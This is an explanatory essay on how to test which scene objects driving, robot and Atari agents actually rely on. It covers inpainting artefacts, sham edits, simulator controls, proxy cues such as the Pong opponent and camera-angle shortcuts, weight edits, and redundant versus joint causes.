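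These are averages over a large set of photographs, and they assume that an artefact is equally strong in any image. That is doubtful for a single street scene. The network may mistake a smudge on a crossing for a pedestrian, even though the same smudge might have no effect on an empty pavement. Borrowing a mask is still useful, since a researcher can take the outline of a car from another scene and erase that shape where there is no car.

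### When the hole keeps the object's shape

A black patch cut to the exact outline of a car still shows that something car-shaped is there. *VLA-Trace* provides good evidence that this matters for robots. It hides parts of a simulated robot's camera images in three ways, and the edits continue while the robot works. Filling the region with the background colour removes most of the object's appearance and edges, filling it with black leaves a silhouette, and a coarse mosaic keeps the rough shape and position. The table shows the fall in success rate for background colour / black / mosaic, in percentage points averaged over four sets of tasks. OpenVLA is another robot VLA, and OpenVLA-OFT is a version that produces movements differently.

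| Hidden region | π0.5 | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object to be handled | 76 / 46 / 29 | 48 / 16 / 14 | 60 / 47 / 18 |
| Gripper | 53 / 7 / 12 | 52 / 9 / 35 | 3 / 2 / 0 |
| Whole robot | 56 / 14 / 19 | 69 / 66 / 67 | 18 / 9 / 4 |
| Background | – / 25 / 8 | – / 30 / 3 | – / 27 / 5 |

Background-coloured patches alone would suggest that π0.5 depends heavily on seeing its gripper, whereas black patches alone would suggest that it hardly does. π0.5 probably needs the gripper's position but not its appearance, and the black silhouette still shows that position. But the background-coloured fill might also make the image more unusual for this network. Testing patches of the same size and fill in an unimportant part of the picture would help to distinguish between these explanations.

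Results are easier to trust when different fills produce similar ones. OpenVLA loses between 66 and 69 points when any of the fills replaces the robot, and OpenVLA-OFT loses little when any of them replaces the gripper. Even so, OpenVLA's loss might not come specifically from hiding the robot, because the whole robot covers a larger area than the gripper and any large disturbance there might be harmful.

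The background results are the hardest to interpret. *VLA-Trace* concludes that the policies use the wider layout of the scene. That would fit the large losses when the background is blacked out and the small ones when it is replaced with a mosaic, which preserves the rough layout. But blacking out the background also makes the image very unlike the training images, which would produce the same pattern.

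*VLA-Trace* also includes experiments that cut connections inside the network instead of using patches. When the part of π0.5 that produces actions was cut off from the image, the model's average success fell from 96.9% to 1.0%. Cutting that part off from the task instruction lowered success by only 1.3 points. OpenVLA's success fell from 70.5% to 23.4% without the image and to zero without the text. The small drop when π0.5 lost the instruction suggests that cutting a connection isn't destructive in itself. But these internal edits can have artefacts too. Blocking only a marker at the start of the text and a line break, neither of which describes the task, lowered π0.5's success on the longest tasks by 36 points.

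### What an erased object leaves behind

Photorealistic removal avoids leaving a visible patch, but it has to deal with the object's effects on its surroundings, such as shadows, reflections and the glow of tail lights. In *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (Wen, Madinei and Eckstein, 2026), an image editor asked to remove a television also removed the pink light around it from the wall. An edit confined to the television's outline would have left that light in place, so the wider change is arguably right, since the light would be gone if the television were.

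The new background can also be wrong. According to *CrimEdit* (2025), ordinary inpainting models often put random objects into the gap. Newer removal tools train on pairs of pictures with and without an object, so they also learn to remove its visual effects. Even a convincing fill can mislead a network. *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?* (2026) gives examples of inpainted pictures that looked coherent but led captioning models to misidentify or misdescribe an object.

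The risk that an edit changes more than the obstacle should grow with the size of the erased area. An edit that erases a bus has to invent the street behind it, and a driving model will react differently depending on whether that street contains open road, another car or a crossing. In Panda and colleagues' street scenes, the object whose removal shifted the path most covered 38,706 pixels on average, the runner-up 13,932, and objects below fifth place fewer than 5,000. They take this to mean that larger objects have more influence. That is plausible because nearby vehicles look large and matter to a driver, but removing a larger object also adds more invented street, which could explain part of the shift.

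Panda and colleagues argue that because their inpainting is photorealistic, they can interpret changes in the path as responses to the object and not to rendering artefacts. Their own analysis of the network's internals gives some reason for doubt. The part of Alpamayo 1 that produces the path magnified the differences it received more than 100-fold on average. In about 17% of removals, they found almost no difference at the point where the language model passes information to this part, yet the path still changed noticeably, in one scene by up to 1.18 metres. They suspect that the removal influenced the path by another route. After such magnification, tiny flaws in the inpainting or ordinary variation between runs could produce changes that look the same.

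Wen and colleagues did more to check their edits. They study models that describe scenes in a sentence, and measure an object's importance by how much the description changes when the object is removed. One finding was that models are more sensitive than people to an object's size. To test whether the editing tool had caused this, they remade all 1,306 edited pictures with an older inpainting model of a different design and ran all 19 models again. The main differences between models and people remained. The amount each edit changed outside the object's outline was also only weakly correlated with the object's size (about 0.17 in magnitude).

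These checks suit a comparison between models and people, since both saw the same edited pictures and would have been exposed to the same flaws. They are less adequate for a claim that one pedestrian changed one car's path, because an artefact that affects people and models equally would not bias the comparison but could still change the path. The human inspection was also narrow, since fourteen people judged whether the object had disappeared, but nobody asked them whether anything strange had taken its place.

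### Erasing the object that a driving model named

Manalu and colleagues took unusual care over removal. They worked with three driving VLAs, Alpamayo-1.5, its predecessor Alpamayo-R1 and AutoVLA, on recordings of real traffic, and tried to erase the object each model had given as the reason for its manoeuvre:

1. They extracted the key object from the model's written reason, such as "the stopped truck", and kept the scene only if the phrase referred to one removable physical object.
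2. A detector that accepts free text found the object in the first frame where it was visible, and a segmentation model traced its outline.
3. Another model followed the outline through the remaining frames. They repeated this for every camera that showed the object, then corrected the outlines by hand.
4. A removal tool erased the object from all these frames.

To choose the tool, they had five people rate samples of edited frames from 1 to 5. The raters first judged how realistic an edited frame looked without seeing the original, then compared the two side by side for the remaining questions.

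| | DiffuEraser | RORem | ObjectClear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall realism | 3.19 | 3.40 | 4.45 |
| Object gone and background well restored | 3.24 | 3.65 | 4.64 |
| Shadows, reflections and glare gone | 3.21 | 3.44 | 4.67 |
| Rest of the picture preserved | 3.96 | 4.12 | 4.70 |
| Average | 3.40 | 3.65 | 4.61 |

ObjectClear did best on every question, with its largest lead over RORem on shadows, reflections and glare. It can edit beyond the outline it is given, which helps remove effects that fall outside the object. But it works on single images, whereas DiffuEraser is made for video and is designed to keep the new background consistent from frame to frame. Consistency matters because the models being explained receive several frames at once, and a patch of road that flickers between frames could look like movement. None of the four questions covered flicker.

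After editing, Manalu and colleagues inspected the frames again. They excluded a scene if the object was still visible, if something else in the picture still revealed its presence, or if the edit had left a substantial flaw. This left 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

They needed a scale for judging changes in the path, since a shift of half a metre may be large for one model and small for another. So they blanked the cameras entirely and measured how far the path moved. On these recordings, the average shift was 3.28 metres for Alpamayo-1.5, 3.24 for Alpamayo-R1 and 2.58 for AutoVLA. This scale makes models easier to compare, but a black camera feed is a very unnatural input, so the scale partly reflects how each model copes with broken cameras. They use the scale extensively for edits to the written reasons, but give no average path shift for the removed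 objects, so readers can't tell how large the effect of a removal was.

After a removal, none of the models still cited the erased object as present or relevant, which suggests that the models, like the human inspectors, no longer detected it. But the path did not always match the model's new stated reason. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because a stopped truck blocked the left side of its lane. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, yet its path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues give examples of such mismatches but don't say how common they were.

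An editing artefact is unlikely to explain the mismatch, because it also occurs in unedited scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's stated plan was to move left or right in 155 unedited scenes, but its path ended on the stated side in only 71. The figures were 59 out of 121 for Alpamayo-R1 and 66 out of 74 for AutoVLA. The median end points of Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths were only a centimetre apart sideways.

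These figures may understate how often the Alpamayo models follow their reasons. Manalu and colleagues judged which side the car moved to by where its path ended. A car that nudges right within its lane while the road bends left will end up on the left, so its path would count as contradicting its reason. Counting only straight roads would show how much this affects the figures.

Their experiments on the written reasons give stronger evidence about whether the text matters, because they include a control that the image experiments lack. They replaced a model's reason with an altered one and measured how far the path moved. They also replaced it with a paraphrase that kept the meaning, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

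Δ = d(altered reason) − d(paraphrase)

A model that reacts to any new wording will react to both a paraphrase and a reason that states a different decision, so the difference between its reactions isolates the effect of the change in meaning. Rewriting the reason to state a different decision moved Alpamayo-1.5's path 0.64 metres more than paraphrasing it did, a difference equal to 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. For AutoVLA, stating a different decision moved the path only 0.26 metres more than paraphrasing did, while deleting the text moved it 0.67 metres more. AutoVLA seems to depend more on having some text than on what most of that text says.

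### An edit that leaves the obstacle in place

The direct counterpart of the paraphrase for images is the *sham edit*, an edit of the same kind and size as the real one that leaves the object under test in place. The name recalls sham surgery, in which a surgeon makes the incision but omits the treatment, so that researchers can separate the effect of the treatment from that of the operation itself. Neither Manalu and colleagues nor Panda and colleagues describe sham removals. Without them, even a large shift in the path could partly be a response to inpainting itself.

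A researcher who removes a parked van from an image could run the same tool on a van-shaped patch of empty road or wall. The patch contains nothing to remove, so a good tool should return nearly the same picture, and any large change in the car's path must come from the editing or from variation between runs. The patch should be about as close to the car's route as the van is, because a flaw in the sky is less likely to affect steering than one in the next lane. Alternatively, the researcher could mask the van and have a generator draw it again. This edit is in exactly the right place, but the new van may differ from the old one in ways that matter, such as having its brake lights on.

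Suppose that erasing the van moves the path by 0.50 metres. If sham edits of the same size typically move it by 0.05 metres, the van's absence probably caused most of the shift. If they typically move it by 0.45 metres, the result is very little evidence that the path depends on the van. One sham edit isn't enough to tell these cases apart because its effect depends on where it falls, so a fair comparison needs a set of sham edits and a suitable statistical test.

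Sham edits can't reveal every problem. An empty patch of road casts no shadow, so a sham edit there won't show what happens when the real removal leaves the van's shadow behind. It also won't show that the generator painted a cyclist into the larger gap behind the van. The best control for leftover traces is to remove the object's shadow and reflections along with it, and then to inspect the result as Manalu and colleagues did. Erasing the shadow alone also helps. If that moves the path nearly as far as erasing the van and its shadow together, the model may have been responding to the shadow.

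To check whether the invented background affects the path, researchers can repeat the removal with several tools, or with several random seeds of one tool, and compare the resulting paths. If the path shifts the same way whether the gap is filled with plain asphalt, a kerb or a hedge, the particular filling can't be the reason. Tools trained on similar pictures may still make the same mistakes, so it is better to combine methods that fail in different ways, such as blurring, which removes detail without inventing a new object, and inpainting, which leaves no obvious smudge.

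### Making the same change in a simulator

A simulator allows a more direct check, because it can delete the van from the scene itself, as Atrey and colleagues did with objects in Atari games, and then redraw the picture. The new picture shows the street that was actually behind the van, and the van's shadow and reflections are also gone if the simulator models them.

The researcher can also use the inpainting tool to remove the van from the original simulated picture, then give the policy both this picture and the one rendered without the van. Since neither contains the van, any difference in the output beyond the usual variation between runs must come from the tool. Repeating this over many scenes with several tools would show how much each tool's artefacts typically affect this policy, and which tool affects it least. This test is more informative than asking people how realistic the pictures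 look, because the policy may be affected by flaws that people overlook and unaffected by those they notice.

For a fair comparison, the researcher has to delete the van at the same frozen moment and leave the car's position, speed and earlier frames otherwise unchanged. If the van is missing from the start of the drive, the car may arrive at a different place or speed, and the two pictures will differ in more than the van. If the model receives several frames, the simulator should redraw all of them without the van while keeping the car on its original course.

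The result may not transfer fully to real video. Simulated streets tend to be cleaner and more regular than real ones, so their backgrounds may be easier for a tool to fill. If the policy was trained on real roads, every simulated image may also differ slightly from its training data, even before editing. Researchers studying recorded traffic still need to make sham edits to those recordings.

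## Does the agent use the obstacle or something that goes with it?

Even an edit that leaves no trace can mislead when the agent relies on a proxy cue. Suppose barriers at roadworks always stand among orange cones in a driving model's training videos. The model may learn to steer around the cones. If a researcher erases the whole site, the model drives straight on, whether it uses the barrier or the cones. If the researcher erases only the barrier, the model still steers around the cones. This shows that the model didn't need the barrier in that scene, but not what it used instead.

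Training leads agents to use such cues because it rewards the right action, whatever the agent bases it on. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) expect agents to learn a proxy when it accompanies the real goal throughout training and is easier to learn, for example because it looks simpler or occurs more often. As long as the two stay together, the agent performs well, so people have little reason to check which one it learned.

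### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball, and the first to reach 21 points wins. Researchers usually report the agent's points minus the opponent's, so scores run from −21 to 21. The built-in opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a small delay. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) had a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle in every tenth frame, and found a correlation of 0.996. An agent can therefore estimate the ball's height from the opponent's paddle.

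They noticed this while studying agents whose decisions people can read, because a decision tree picks each action from a list of objects and their positions. In one Pong scene, the tree chose its action from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. They suggest that the opponent was the more reliable cue because the ball flickers.

To find out whether ordinary agents that see pixels do the same, they made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. An agent trained with PPO had averaged 16.4 in the normal game. With the opponent hidden, it did about as badly as random play, which scores −20.7. The scores of agents trained with another method, DQN, also collapsed. Importance maps had marked the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if the agent watched the ball and aimed past its opponent. But an agent that used the opponent only for aiming should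 still have returned the ball, and this one couldn't, although the ball was visible.

A screen without an opponent is also unfamiliar, which could have confused the agent. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, therefore describe a version in which the opponent stays visible but stops being a good guide to the ball. They change the game's memory while it runs:

1. They compare the ball's position in the current and previous frames to see which way it is going.
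2. If it is going towards the agent, they keep the opponent at the height where it last hit the ball.
3. Once the agent has returned the ball, they let the opponent move normally again.

The game stores the opponent's height in two places. It overwrites one of them, so changing that value has no effect, and the researchers had to find the one that moves the paddle.

In this version, the PPO agent's score fell from 16.0 to −12.6. A PPO agent trained on the altered game from the start scored 18.1, so the task had not become harder. Human players, who played poorly, improved slightly, from −13.7 to −12.2.

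Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, repeated the test with six training methods.

| Training method | Normal game | Opponent stands still after its shot |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Five of the six methods produced agents that lost badly once the opponent stood still. The IMPALA agents were weaker than most in the normal game but hardly got worse after this change, so training on ordinary Pong doesn't always make agents rely on the proxy. They used a different network as well as a different training method, so it is unclear why their performance held steady.

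The correlation of 0.996 needs a small qualification. A good agent wins points by sending the ball where the opponent isn't, so the two heights must differ more often in its games than in random play. But they differ mainly while the ball is travelling away from the agent. When the ball is coming back and the agent has to position its paddle, the opponent has just hit the ball and is still following it.

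### Two readings of the Pong maps

Greydanus and colleagues had interpreted their Pong maps differently in 2018. Their agent beat the opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. When they watched it play, they first thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. After seeing the maps, they concluded that it used a precise series of actions to exploit the opponent's predictability.

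In both readings, the agent depends too much on this particular opponent, but the mechanisms differ. An agent that has memorized a series of actions needs to see little of the screen, while one that infers the ball's height from the opponent needs to see the opponent all the time. Each reading may be right about its own agent, since Greydanus and colleagues' agent had a memory and the PPO agents did not. But Greydanus and colleagues never altered the opponent's behaviour, so their reading remained a guess.

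They made a similar guess about Ms. Pacman, where the agent changes how corridors look by eating the dots in them. Several partly trained agents seemed to follow the corridors "as a proxy for the PacMan's location". A simple test would be to restore the dots in a visited corridor, or remove them from an unvisited one, while leaving Pacman in place.

### Why hiding more of the ordinary picture does not separate the two

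Hiding the opponent was itself a perturbation of the picture, and it did expose a problem that the maps had not. But hiding things in ordinary frames can't show how much an agent relies on each of two cues that normally agree. Suppose the agent moves its paddle to the height

h = w_b · b + w_e · e

where b is the ball's height, e is the opponent's height, and the weights w_b and w_e add up to 1. In ordinary play, b and e are nearly equal, so h is nearly equal to b whatever the weights are. Even a million ordinary frames would fit an agent that uses only the ball as well as one that uses only the opponent.

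Hiding the ball removes b from the image, and the formula doesn't cover that case. The network may rely on the opponent instead, hold its paddle still or move erratically. The result depends on how it handles a missing ball, which it seldom or never had to do in training. Repeating the test with more masks and more ordinary frames gives a more precise answer to the same question.

Moving one object while the other stays put reveals how much weight the agent gives to each. If the opponent is 40 pixels above the ball, the agent's paddle ends up 40 × w_e pixels too high, where w_e is the weight on the opponent. The paddle is 16 pixels tall, so it misses if its centre is more than about 8 pixels off, which happens whenever w_e is greater than 0.2. An agent that relies 70% on the ball and 30% on the opponent would therefore miss. The collapse in score shows that the opponent's position matters,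 but not that the agent ignores the ball. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to record where the paddle goes, not just who wins the point.

One can sometimes move an object by editing the picture. This is fairly easy in Pong because the background is plain, although the ball has to move consistently in all the frames the agent receives. In a street scene, it is usually better to change the environment itself, for example by placing the barrier and the cones in separate scenes.

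Some cues can't be masked. The Nuisance Mass Ratio from the robot experiments measures how much of an importance map falls on irrelevant regions, but the camera angle affects every pixel, including those that show the object the robot is supposed to pick up.

Separating two things that always went together also puts the agent in an unfamiliar situation, so a lower score alone doesn't show that it followed the wrong cue. In Freeway, another Atari game, a chicken must cross a road full of cars. When Blüml and colleagues stopped all the cars, which should make crossing trivial, the C51 agents' score fell from 32 to 0, while the IMPALA agents' rose from 33 to 35. In another version, where the cars stop at the edge, the C51 agents scored 34 and the IMPALA agents only 11. Neither version has moving traffic, so reliance on moving cars can't explain both results.

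Evidence that an agent relies on a proxy is more convincing if the agent remains competent and does what the proxy would predict. In Pong, its paddle would move smoothly to the opponent's height and stay there while the ball passes. The published scores don't show whether this happens.

### Earlier cases: the coin and the brake light

In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When Langosco and colleagues put it in a random place, the agent generally ignored it but still ran and jumped skilfully to the end of the level. The best explanation is that the agent had learned to go right.

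An agent's success rate is easy to misread without a baseline. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. The trained agent may have done better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Going right and going to the wall at the end of the level also coincide in training, so Langosco and colleagues separated these too. They made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and in 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values. The agent's actions and its reward estimates therefore relied on different proxies, which is a good reason not to explain an action with a map of the reward estimate.

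A proxy can also be a property of the object itself. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Erasing the yellow line would have shown only that the agent responds to the line.

In imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy an expert's actions, people call this problem causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with two driving models. One gets images of the road and the dashboard, including a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other gets the same images with the dashboard covered. Both models predict the driver's actions well in the recordings, but on the road only the second brakes for pedestrians. The first has learned to brake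 when the light is on, and since the light comes on only after somebody brakes, the model never starts braking.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the hazard, here a pedestrian, as a common cause of both the light and the braking. A driver who braked for a pedestrian a moment ago is usually still braking, and the light is still on.

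In this example, the answer can depend on which edit we make. If we erase the pedestrian from a recorded frame and leave the light on, the first model keeps braking, which correctly suggests that it isn't responding to the pedestrian. A generated scene without braking would probably lack both the pedestrian and the light, so we couldn't tell from it which one mattered.

de Haan and colleagues also created the problem on purpose by displaying the agent's previous action as a small number on the screen of three Atari games. This resembles the hint pixels of Greydanus and colleagues, but the number showed what the expert had just done and not what it would do next. In Pong, policies that saw the number predicted the expert's moves better on held-out recordings but played worse.

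Their solution is to train one policy that can work with any subset of its inputs. If there are n inputs, a list G of n zeros and ones specifies which of them the policy may use, and the policy computes

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

where ⊙ sets the excluded inputs to zero. There are 2ⁿ possible lists. The researchers then let the policy act with different lists and keep the one that earns the most reward, or they ask the expert what to do in situations where the lists lead to different actions. For the car, this would mean finding that it drives better when it can't use the brake light. The method assumes that the inputs correspond to separate things in the world, which pixels do not, so images first have to go through a network that separates them.

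De Haan and colleagues also have a different goal, which is to find out what the *expert* responded to so that they can train a better policy. An image edit is used to explain the existing policy, so it has to show what that policy responds to, even if that is the brake light.

### Robots that follow the camera angle

Large robot models from 2025 and 2026 still commonly rely on proxy cues. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) told three such models in a simulator to put a spoon on a towel. All three instead picked up a Coke can, which was a task from a different part of their training data.

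They trace this to how people collect robot data. Each laboratory records a few tasks with a few camera positions, so the view often reveals the task. To measure how closely two things are tied in the data, they use the normalized mutual information

Ī(u, v) = 2 I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

Here u is what the task depends on, such as the instruction and the object's position, and v is something irrelevant, such as the viewpoint. I(u, v) is how much knowing one tells us about the other, and H is entropy, a measure of variety. For two equally large data sets that have no tasks or viewpoints in common, and in which tasks and viewpoints mix freely within each set, this becomes

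Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the sum of the four entropies within the sets, in bits. If each set has only one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the tie is perfect, with a value of 1. If each has two equally common tasks and two equally common viewpoints, every entropy is 1 bit, C is 4 and the value falls to 0.5. Sharing tasks or viewpoints between the sets can weaken the tie further.

Xing and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm. They trained π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on two tasks, each filmed from a different viewpoint, and then swapped the viewpoints. They recorded how often the robot did what it was told. People also rated how far it instead did the task paired with that viewpoint in training, and these ratings give the "shortcut degree". *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and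 colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test in a simulator with a different model.

| Study and training | Shortcut degree | Success after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues: each task from one viewpoint | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| The same, plus a third object filmed from both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 |
| The same as the first, plus generated images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Kim and colleagues: standard training | 0.73 | 0 |
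| Kim and colleagues: their method, DILL | 0.05 | 0.58 |

These tests are strong evidence of a proxy because the robots often carried out the task that went with the camera angle, rather than simply failing. Similarly, the CoinRun agent ran to where the coin used to be. However, the real-robot experiment is small, and the shortcut degree depends on human judgement.

The third object wasn't in the test, but the robot had to handle it from both viewpoints, so the viewpoint no longer determined the task. The extra data alone probably doesn't explain the benefit, because variety helps only if it separates the cue from the task. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints in a simulator from 2 to 10 but gave every task its own viewpoint, the success rate of another model, MiniVLA, fell to zero.

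The same thing happens in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues found that agents were much more likely to pursue the coin if just 2% of their training levels had it in a random place. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. More variation was needed in a maze where the reward was cheese, as agents kept relying on its usual location until the region in which it could appear was quite large.

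Kim and colleagues break the correlation without collecting new robot data. Their method, DILL, trains an encoder on altered versions of the same recordings, with different viewpoints, lighting and backgrounds, so that it represents task progress separately from the scene's appearance. The robot policy then learns to predict the near-future task representation and bases its actions partly on that prediction. After the swap, success is only 0.58 but the shortcut degree is 0.05, so most of the remaining failures seem to have causes other than the shortcut.

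A drop in performance under a new camera angle is weaker evidence than a swap. On a benchmark with altered scenes, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 95.3% to 10.4% when the camera changed, while DILL's fell from 81.6% to 68.4%. OpenVLA-OFT may have used the viewpoint as a cue for the task, or it may have misjudged distances from an unfamiliar angle.

Objects and layouts can also override the instruction. *CofactVLA* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes robots that habitually grasp the most prominent object whatever the text says. Its method works out what the model would do without the instruction and shifts the model's action away from that. On a wider version of the same benchmark, the method succeeded 69.1% of the time, compared with 53.6% for π0. But it was built on the newer π0.5, and the paper doesn't report how π0.5 performs alone on this benchmark, so it is unclear how much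 of the gain comes from the method.

This may also explain why, in *VLA-Trace*, cutting off the action-producing part of π0.5 from the instruction did so little harm. If each familiar scene goes with one task, the robot can work out the task from the picture alone. Giving it different instructions in the same scene would show whether it uses them.

Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they demonstrate shortcuts without identifying which ones models use after training on very large datasets. To design a swap test for viewpoint, someone must first suspect that the model relies on it. Importance maps and counterfactual images can help by suggesting which cues to vary.

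### Cars that stay stopped

A well-known proxy in driving models is the car's own speed. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes the "inertia problem", in which a policy that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped, because in recordings a stationary car is nearly always still stationary a fraction of a second later. In the related "copycat problem", a policy that sees its recent history learns to repeat its last action.

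Suppose such a car is waiting behind a lorry and doesn't move when we erase the lorry from the image. The policy may still have braked because of the lorry, and now be standing still because its speed is zero. We would have to vary the lorry and the speed separately, by showing the road with and without the lorry, both at zero speed and while the car is moving. A similar proxy might explain why Alpamayo-1.5's planned path stayed about the same after Manalu and colleagues erased a stopped truck. The model could have been following the lane or continuing its earlier motion.

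The driving figures that de Haan and colleagues cite are older and come from a video game with nearly photorealistic streets. A model that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that didn't (perplexity 0.834 against 0.989; lower is better). But it drove only about half as far (145 against 269) and had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4), though collision counts varied widely between runs. Good predictions on recorded traffic are therefore weak evidence that a planner responds to obstacles for the right reason.

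Researchers disagree about what to call these failures. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* cites one paper that denies causal confusion and instead blames the policy's own mistakes, which lead it into situations the expert never met. The two explanations are compatible, since a proxy does no harm until something separates it from the real cause, and the policy's own actions can do that. The November 2026 paper calls the problem "a standing hazard" because each instance has needed its own fix or costly help from an expert. More data of the same kind may not help. In one design it analyses, copying an input exactly solves the training problem, so no amount of data would remove the shortcut.

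### Blinding an agent by editing its weights

Researchers can also edit the network instead of the image. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton and colleagues analysed which internal features of a CoinRun agent responded to which things on the screen. They then edited the agent's weights by hand to make it blind to certain hazards, while trying to leave the rest of its behaviour unchanged. To check the edits, they had the edited agents play and looked at which hazards made them fail.

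If an agent blinded to buzzsaws starts dying at them but copes with enemies as well as before, that is good evidence that the edited features helped it avoid buzzsaws. The picture itself is not edited, so no smudge or invented background could explain the change. The buzzsaw is also still present and deadly, so the test shows how much losing the information hurts the agent's play over a whole level. The other hazards serve as a control, because an edit that damaged the network generally should make the agent worse at all of them.

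Counting failures per encounter would be better than counting total failures. An agent that dies at the first buzzsaw never reaches the enemies further on, so its total failures at enemies could fall just because it meets fewer of them.

The evidence also depends on labelling the features correctly. A feature that is active near buzzsaws in ordinary levels may respond to the kind of platform on which buzzsaws usually stand. Removing it would still make the agent run into buzzsaws, and the failures for each type of hazard would be the same as if the feature detected buzzsaws themselves. So a weight edit tested only on ordinary levels can't distinguish an obstacle from a proxy cue any better than a mask can. Distinguishing them would require placing buzzsaws elsewhere and checking whether the unedited agent still avoids them and whether the edit still changes its behaviour there.

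If a weight edit has no effect, the agent may still use the obstacle, because another part of the network could carry the same information. Weight edits also require access to the network and a detailed analysis of it, which is far more work for a large driving model than for a small game agent. They are most useful as additional evidence alongside image edits, since the two methods are likely to have different errors. If moving the buzzsaw in the game and editing the weights so that the network no longer detects it both indicate that the agent depends on the buzzsaw, the result is much less likely to be an artefact of either method.

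## Which change in the scene and which change in behaviour count as dependence?

People can disagree about whether an agent's choice depended on an obstacle even when the edit is clean and the agent responds to the obstacle itself. They may compare the real scene with different alternatives, or measure different parts of the agent's behaviour.

### Two oncoming cars at a junction

*Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) describes a car that is about to turn left at a T-junction but has to give way to two approaching cars. If either one is removed, the other still blocks the turn, so the car still stops. Removing one object at a time, as Li and colleagues did to find out what made a driver stop, would therefore lead to the conclusion that neither approaching car matters.

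Lusvarghi and colleagues instead start with an empty road and add one object at a time. Autoware, an open-source driving system, plans a path with and without the added vehicle, and the effect is measured as the average distance between the two paths over the next five seconds. In one example, a vehicle about to cross the car's path shifts the plan by 6.1 metres because the car has to slow down, while a vehicle that stops and gives way shifts it by 0. At the T-junction, either approaching vehicle is enough on its own to make the car stop, so both count as relevant. The planner receives each vehicle's position and predicted movement rather than an image, so there are no editing artefacts.

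The two approaching cars at the T-junction are *redundant causes*. Either would be enough alone, so removing one changes nothing. Lusvarghi and colleagues write that the two objects "are confounding each other's relevance", but "confounding" is the wrong word because a confounder is a common cause, like the bend in the road in Enduro, and neither car is a common cause of anything here.

The label matters because the usual way to address confounding is to intervene, and removing a car is already an intervention. The removal correctly shows that the agent would have stopped without that vehicle, but it doesn't establish whether the vehicle was a reason for stopping.

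### Two slow cars side by side

Adding objects to an empty road fails in the opposite case. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, show a road where two slow cars occupy both lanes, so the car behind them has to slow down. It could drive on if the slow car in its own lane were removed, or overtake if the one in the other lane were removed, so removal marks both as relevant.

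Now suppose we start with an empty road. Adding only the slow car in the other lane should have no effect, because the agent's own lane is still free. Adding only the slow car in the agent's lane should make the agent change lanes, but not slow down. The two slow cars are *joint causes* of the slowing, because the agent slows only when both are present. If we add them one at a time, we find only the car in the agent's lane if we measure any change in the path, and neither car if we measure only speed.

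Lusvarghi and colleagues did not encounter this problem because their junction had only one lane in each direction, and they leave for future work how objects affect each other's relevance. But the problem matters for their proposal that a car use the scores to save computing power by ignoring irrelevant objects. A car that ignored the vehicle in the other lane might change lanes into it. Scores based on removal would be just as dangerous at the T-junction, where the car would ignore both approaching vehicles and turn in front of them.

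### What the standard definitions return

Removing an object and checking whether the outcome changes is a *but-for test*. Lawyers use the same test to decide whether B would have happened but for A. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, applies several definitions of a cause to a forest fire that follows a lightning strike and an arsonist's match. In one version, either alone would have burned down the forest, as with the two cars at the T-junction. In the other, the fire needed both the lightning and the match, as with the two slow cars.

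Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of an *actual cause* in 2001 that also covers redundant causes. Roughly, it lets us change other things before we apply the but-for test. At the T-junction, if we imagine that car B is absent, the stop depends on car A, so A is a cause. The same reasoning makes B a cause. Further conditions limit which changes we can make. In particular, the outcome must still occur when A is present and B is absent.

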